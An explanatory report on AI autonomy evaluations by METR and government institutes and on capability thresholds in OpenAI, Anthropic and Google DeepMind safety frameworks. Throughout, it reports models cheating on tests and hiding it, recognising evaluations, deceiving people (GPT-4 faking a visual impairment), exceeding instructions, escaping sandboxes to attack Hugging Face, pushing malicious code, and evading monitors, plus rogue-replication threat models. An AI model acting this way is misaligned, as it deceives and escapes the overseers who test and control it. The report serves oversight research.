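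On balance, missing or single-layered isolation explains more of the incidents, but the models' growing ability explains the most serious one. Closing connections and checking configurations should prevent most repeats of the Irregular and AISI cases, even with much better models. Virtual machines and separate network controls should also make another ExploitGym attack less likely, but persistent agents may find new flaws in those too. A sandbox that contained one model therefore needs to be tested again with the next, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

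## Autonomy evaluations by METR and government institutes

Besides testing whether models can hack, developers and outside groups run autonomy evaluations, which measure how much a model can do on its own. If a model soon gets stuck without help, a company can release it under fairly light restrictions. A model that could run a research project, or keep copies of itself running on rented computers, calls for stronger safeguards or a delay. An evaluation becomes a release gate only if someone with power over the release acts on the result.

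METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its first evaluation in March 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, also test models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it.

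METR starts with more than a hundred automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, for example, METR treats the task as two hours long. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

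Next, METR connects the model to a harness and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR also checks that the model's token budget was large enough.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

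P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the runs. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty.

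Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the tasks it can handle by a factor of about ten. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.41. A three-hour task is two doublings shorter than 12 hours, so the exponent is −0.82 and the predicted chance of success is about 69%. For a 48-hour task, which is two doublings longer, the predicted chance is about 31%.

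A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work.

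### Estimates up to mid-2026

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
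| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The intervals widen quickly as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the figure for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the test effectively could not set an upper limit.

The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. If a model succeeds at almost everything in the test, METR has to guess where its success rate would fall to half. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the latest model on its list, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, because METR would need to pay professionals to spend weeks on each one.

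METR also lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 without estimates. It has limited staff, an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and it publishes only estimates it is confident in. A missing estimate therefore doesn't indicate whether a model is dangerous.

Some critics thought people were reading too much into these estimates even before models reached the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* says that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025" and argues that time horizons may add little to a plain accuracy score. That is a fair warning about comparing two models with similar scores, but the long-term trend is harder to dismiss. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a reassuring result from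 one model would become a poor guide to its successors within months.

### From a measurement to a safety judgement

When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, its test could still measure time horizons longer than the model's. METR used GPT-5's horizon to assess three threats: AI that greatly speeds up AI research, AI that sabotages research or misleads the people testing it, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire money and computers, maintain themselves and avoid shutdown. All three would probably require long projects with few mistakes, and GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours was far too short.

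That argument could fail if the model hid its abilities or if its developer had trained it in a way that made the results misleading. METR (2025) therefore examined the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances, which METR mostly had to take on trust.

METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks through automated research or rogue replication. In November it applied this conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered a small improvement with no important changes to affordances, architecture or training incentives. A company that gave such a model much wider affordances therefore could not rely on the earlier conclusion.

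By June 2026 METR could no longer base its conclusions on time-horizon estimates. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol, its unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. METR found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, and did not consider any of its three time-horizon estimates robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

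GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI detected this and told METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

The reassurance looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff and security tools detected signs of trouble, as METR would have expected, but OpenAI let the hacking tests continue. METR warned that a test before release cannot establish whether a company's monitoring works, because checking this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

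METR had tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether agents running on these models could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they would try to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

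METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were much worse at strategy and stealth. They often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish a hard task, though METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

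This judgement is more useful than a time horizon alone because it accounts for the barriers. It also covers agents that a company uses internally and may never release, which a test tied to a public launch would miss.

### AISI and the US testing centre

AISI's best-known autonomy test, RepliBench (2025), divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and keeping the model running there. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

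RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models AISI tested, scored above 50% in 15 of them with ten attempts at each task, and in nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with keeping agents running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

In December 2025 AISI reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. These tests used simplified environments and mostly measured separate steps. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four necessary steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. But developers can no longer assume, as they could in 2023, that a model will fail at nearly every step.

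CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration gave it its present name in June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. It and AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on hacking, biology and software development before release, and published their findings a few weeks after each launch.

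CAISI can test a model with public weights without the company's cooperation. In September 2025 it reported that agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. That test measured security rather than autonomy, and most of CAISI's published work also focuses on security.

| Tester | Access | Control over publication | Power to stop a release |
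|---|---|---|---|
| METR, testing one model | What the developer chooses to provide, or the public version | OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on private information; Anthropic could edit a summary | None |
| AISI | Voluntary access, often before release | AISI decides what to publish but protects developers' sensitive information | None |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements, plus models with public weights | CAISI publishes selected results | None under the 2024 agreements |

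### Whether an evaluation has ever changed a release

No company appears to have publicly cancelled or postponed a release because of an outside autonomy evaluation. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but because it was concerned about the model's skill at hacking.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights were already public, so METR could not have influenced their release. METR published its findings on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 on the day each model launched, and its report on GPT-4o almost three months after launch. Companies may have seen these results earlier, but the public could not use them to object before the models came out.

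Most of these evaluations supported a decision to release. This began with GPT-4, when METR's predecessor gave early versions the task of acquiring resources and copying themselves. The model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a visual impairment. A researcher was helping it carry out its actions, and the models failed at the larger task. OpenAI reported the finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication in the document it published with the model. The testers did not have the final version, so their result was weaker evidence about the model that people received. The reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol served a similar purpose, though METR had better access by then.

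Tests have changed safeguards more often, usually when the tester found a specific flaw, though none of the following cases involved a test of autonomy. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. AISI had also reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as attributing the company's strong biological safeguards partly to worrying results in trials of how much its models helped people with biology.

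METR may have affected safeguards most directly by testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and it published the results in October 2026. When the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors all of them for its most capable models. METR deserves only part of the credit, because the attack on Hugging Face had also given OpenAI a strong reason to make the change.

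Preparing for outside review has also led a developer to discover an incident it had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found the fourth of its hacking incidents while gathering transcripts for METR.

Some restricted releases have no documented link to a test result. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did this at the US government's request, after showing officials what the models could do. R&D World dates this limited launch to 26 June, the same day as METR's report. METR had not found a reason to hold the model back, and OpenAI did not connect the request to a CAISI result. By 9 July, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company was preparing safeguards for worldwide use. The card classes the models as highly capable in hacking and biology but not in self-improvement,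 the category closest to METR's work.

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed another model, citing a safety review. An autonomy result may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that it did. The attack on Hugging Face, which resulted from a hacking test that went wrong, seems to have delayed OpenAI more than any autonomy score has.

### Cheating, test awareness and missing methods

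Cheating makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Reviewers overestimate the model if they miss a case like this, but if they catch it and mark the run as a failure, they may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. A strong model's time horizon depends most on these tasks.

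A model might also act differently because it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, its main disagreement was that this awareness could weaken the evidence that the model was well behaved. Recognising a test is less of a problem when measuring abilities, unless the model deliberately performs badly.

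Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public project during AISI's tests. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The dispute is difficult to settle from outside because both explanations predict good behaviour during the test. Only better training gives much reason to expect good behaviour afterwards.

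Reading a model's reasoning can help, and METR found in early 2026 that the strongest models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. This advantage may be shrinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning. The model nearly reached the limit of the test, and its 50% time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI had estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The people who ran the test had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. These figures aren't comparable with METR's standard time horizons, but they suggest that models can now do considerably more reasoning that nobody can read.

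In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to speak of "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Cotra would rather have companies publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can work out what the auditing standards should be.

This seems right for loss of control as a whole, but less so for narrower claims. An outsider can already check whether a sandbox has an open internet connection, or whether a company monitors its training runs. Those checks don't establish that a model is safe, but a company can act on the results.

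### What METR's reviews found at Anthropic

Since October 2025 METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low, so METR can question the whole argument instead of contributing one test result to it. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared a revised version in response, and METR reviewed it again. The same had happened with the sabotage report in March, and the models stayed available both times.

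Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards justified the same confidence, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

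This kind of reassurance is temporary. If a model is safe because it can't do something, each improvement reduces the safety margin. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples, omitted from the public version, that suggested Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. But the review was fairly light, as the three reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report. The company could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

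Similarly, METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report by Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement may have been literally true, but "about two" would have told readers more. Readers learned of the private estimate only because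 an outsider had read both versions.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

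METR had already tried a smaller version of this. For the Frontier Risk Report, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes used to plan the attacks, as they might with an AI agent. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time. Someone with only ordinary outside access to a model probably could not have learned this.

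Under the new arrangement, Anthropic gives six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

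Redaction was a serious limit. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore know METR's judgement and roughly how much evidence supports it, but they can't check the reasoning.

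This is still an improvement on METR's earlier work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the result as formal oversight. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could edit the summary. METR was assessing whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether the model met any of the company's safety thresholds.

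SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even embedded evaluators cannot hold Anthropic to account, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR itself discloses those ties. It accepts no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access and computing credits, which it also uses for research.

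The objection about authority is the most convincing. METR has criticised Anthropic often enough that its social ties don't seem to have silenced it, and it could hire more people. But a bank supervisor can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't legally remove the supervisor. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides whether to delay a model.

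## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

An outside evaluator can warn a company about a model, but the company's own rules determine what happens next. Anthropic published its rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then adopted broadly similar safety frameworks. Anthropic (2026) counts this among its policy's successes.

Most rules in these frameworks are if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it goes further. To write such a rule, a company has to define the ability, decide what counts as evidence of it, choose the safeguards and say what it will do if they aren't ready.

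Tests rarely prove that a model has a dangerous ability, so companies often act when they can no longer rule it out. In October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. In principle, this means the company should add safeguards when it is uncertain.

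OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because it could cause harm during training or testing.

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, and OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation to the leadership, while at Anthropic the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say.

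### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

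When OpenAI adopted this wording in April 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the threshold "sounds extremely high". Fifteen months later, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some experts thought a model had already crossed it. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported a more cautious view, that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system.

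OpenAI continued to classify GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, as High. The framework's wording allows this, since breaking into one company falls short of "many" hardened systems. But the framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or define "hardened", so an outsider cannot easily check the decision.

OpenAI acted sooner with Astra. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that the model met the threshold.

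One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected some of the answers were in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

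OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also produced an attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

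Tests by Irregular, the outside testing company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not succeed against a fully hardened target. On a strict reading of this evidence, OpenAI could have kept Astra at High, because its experts had shown complete attacks on only two products. It chose the higher level, which was more cautious and more expensive.

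Astra's classification as Critical changed the conditions of its release more than the date. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development for several weeks, then launched it on 3 September, two days after confirming the classification. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also extended its monitoring to customers, using a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

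OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient, but its framework doesn't specify how reliable they must be. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone could reasonably consider 91.5% either excellent or far too low for a model with these abilities, though classifiers would stop some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. The 2025 blog post had already argued that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

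### Thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. The companies worry that such a model could help build a stronger one, which could do the same, until abilities improve faster than anyone can test them.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of that, OpenAI would accept either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of sustained progress in which each model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

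OpenAI mostly tests shorter research tasks. In one evaluation, a model looks for the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored about 78%, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. In other tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model or write efficient code for OpenAI's own chips.

OpenAI published these results on 3 September. On 7 September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that the company had reached a milestone in automating research, with agents taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across its teams. The results and the report can both be true, but they show that the threshold is hard to apply, because it is defined by how much a model helps researchers overall, while most of the tests measure separate tasks.

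OpenAI gave a higher rating to one model in its next major version. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High tier in November, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI had launched both on 17 November. The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said that it generally contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment for release.

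OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed this threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that, according to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside organisations tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking but not in self-improvement. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol did cover self-improvement, but relied partly on OpenAI's own scores.

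Anthropic sets a higher bar in version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the speed of AI progress means. Suppose more computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times more effective each year. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed if a single year brings about the same improvement. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress, because other things, such as a shortage of computing power, can still slow them down.

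In July Anthropic also clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI sped up research but other sources of progress weakened, leaving the overall rate constant, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a constant rate gives little reason to expect that. This is logical, but the threshold is hard to apply because the company has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

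### How autonomous replication lost its place

The first frameworks gave more attention to whether a model could survive on its own. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is close to what METR calls rogue replication. A model that reached this threshold would have needed the stricter safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, but wouldn't automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed that abilities at that level justified those safeguards.

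Later models suggest that Anthropic was right about this. Claude Opus 4.6 can often complete longer tasks than these, yet in early 2026 METR still doubted that a large rogue deployment could survive serious opposition. But a company that raises a threshold as its models approach it will look as if it is avoiding its own rules, even when it has good reasons.

The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

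By February 2026 the lower threshold was becoming hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the lower threshold.

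OpenAI's first framework in December 2023 treated model autonomy as one of its main risks. The 2025 revision kept three "tracked" categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI put self-replication, resistance to shutdown, hidden abilities and evasion of safeguards into new "research" categories. Research categories have no High or Critical level, so a model's ability to copy itself would not be enough to trigger safeguards.

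According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI considered its understanding or its tests inadequate in these areas. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading important risks. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more positive about the structure and welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but described the proposed safeguards against them as inadequate.

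The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the critics' case. It required skill at hacking, which OpenAI tracked, but people were surprised that agents got around their restrictions without being asked, and that behavior is much closer to the research categories. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training. It had already given loss of control its own risk tiers in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May to show how its practices fit new laws. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

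The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented computers. In 2025 Google replaced it with levels for models that can understand their situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google also sets early-warning levels below its main thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

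| Ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Widely trusted AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to catastrophe | Research category with no level that triggers safeguards | Enough awareness and stealth to undermine human control |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher. Critical: full automation | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates a research team |
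| Autonomous cyberattack | No separate threshold | Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Significant help with high-impact attacks |

Anthropic has no fixed test for its autonomy threshold. It assesses what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how well it monitors them, then publishes its argument that the risk is low. METR agreed, with reservations, that the risk from the July models was low.

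Anthropic's lack of a cyberattack threshold is surprising, because the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over the model's skill at hacking, even though no threshold required it to.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

Thresholds for biological weapons have produced clearer results than those for agents, although the evidence behind them is not much better. They specify a particular harm and who might cause it. Anthropic's lower threshold, for example, is whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July, both without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company also supported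 a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Acting on uncertain evidence was practical because classifiers can block a narrow set of dangerous topics that few customers need. Agentic abilities are much harder to restrict, because the skills that would let a model automate research or attack a network also make it useful for ordinary programming. Classifiers that screen customers' requests also do little to stop a model from misbehaving during the company's own research.

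### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this commitment and related procedures, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the stricter industry-wide standard alone.

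One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than it expected, and it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic also said it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results were not persuasive, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

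Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. A report from the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

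The last reason was competition. If Anthropic paused while other companies continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. The overall risk to the world could then rise even as the risk from Anthropic's own models fell.

Critics reply that Anthropic broke a promise. In its October 2024 changelog, the company still affirmed "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It had rivals when it made that commitment, and a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before it was tested, admitting in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful companies continued, "has not yet arisen".

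Anthropic's defence is that it always described the policy as a living document. The 2024 version also warned that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Outsiders therefore had good reason not to treat the promise as absolute, but they could still reasonably have relied on it. A commitment is much weaker than it seems if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

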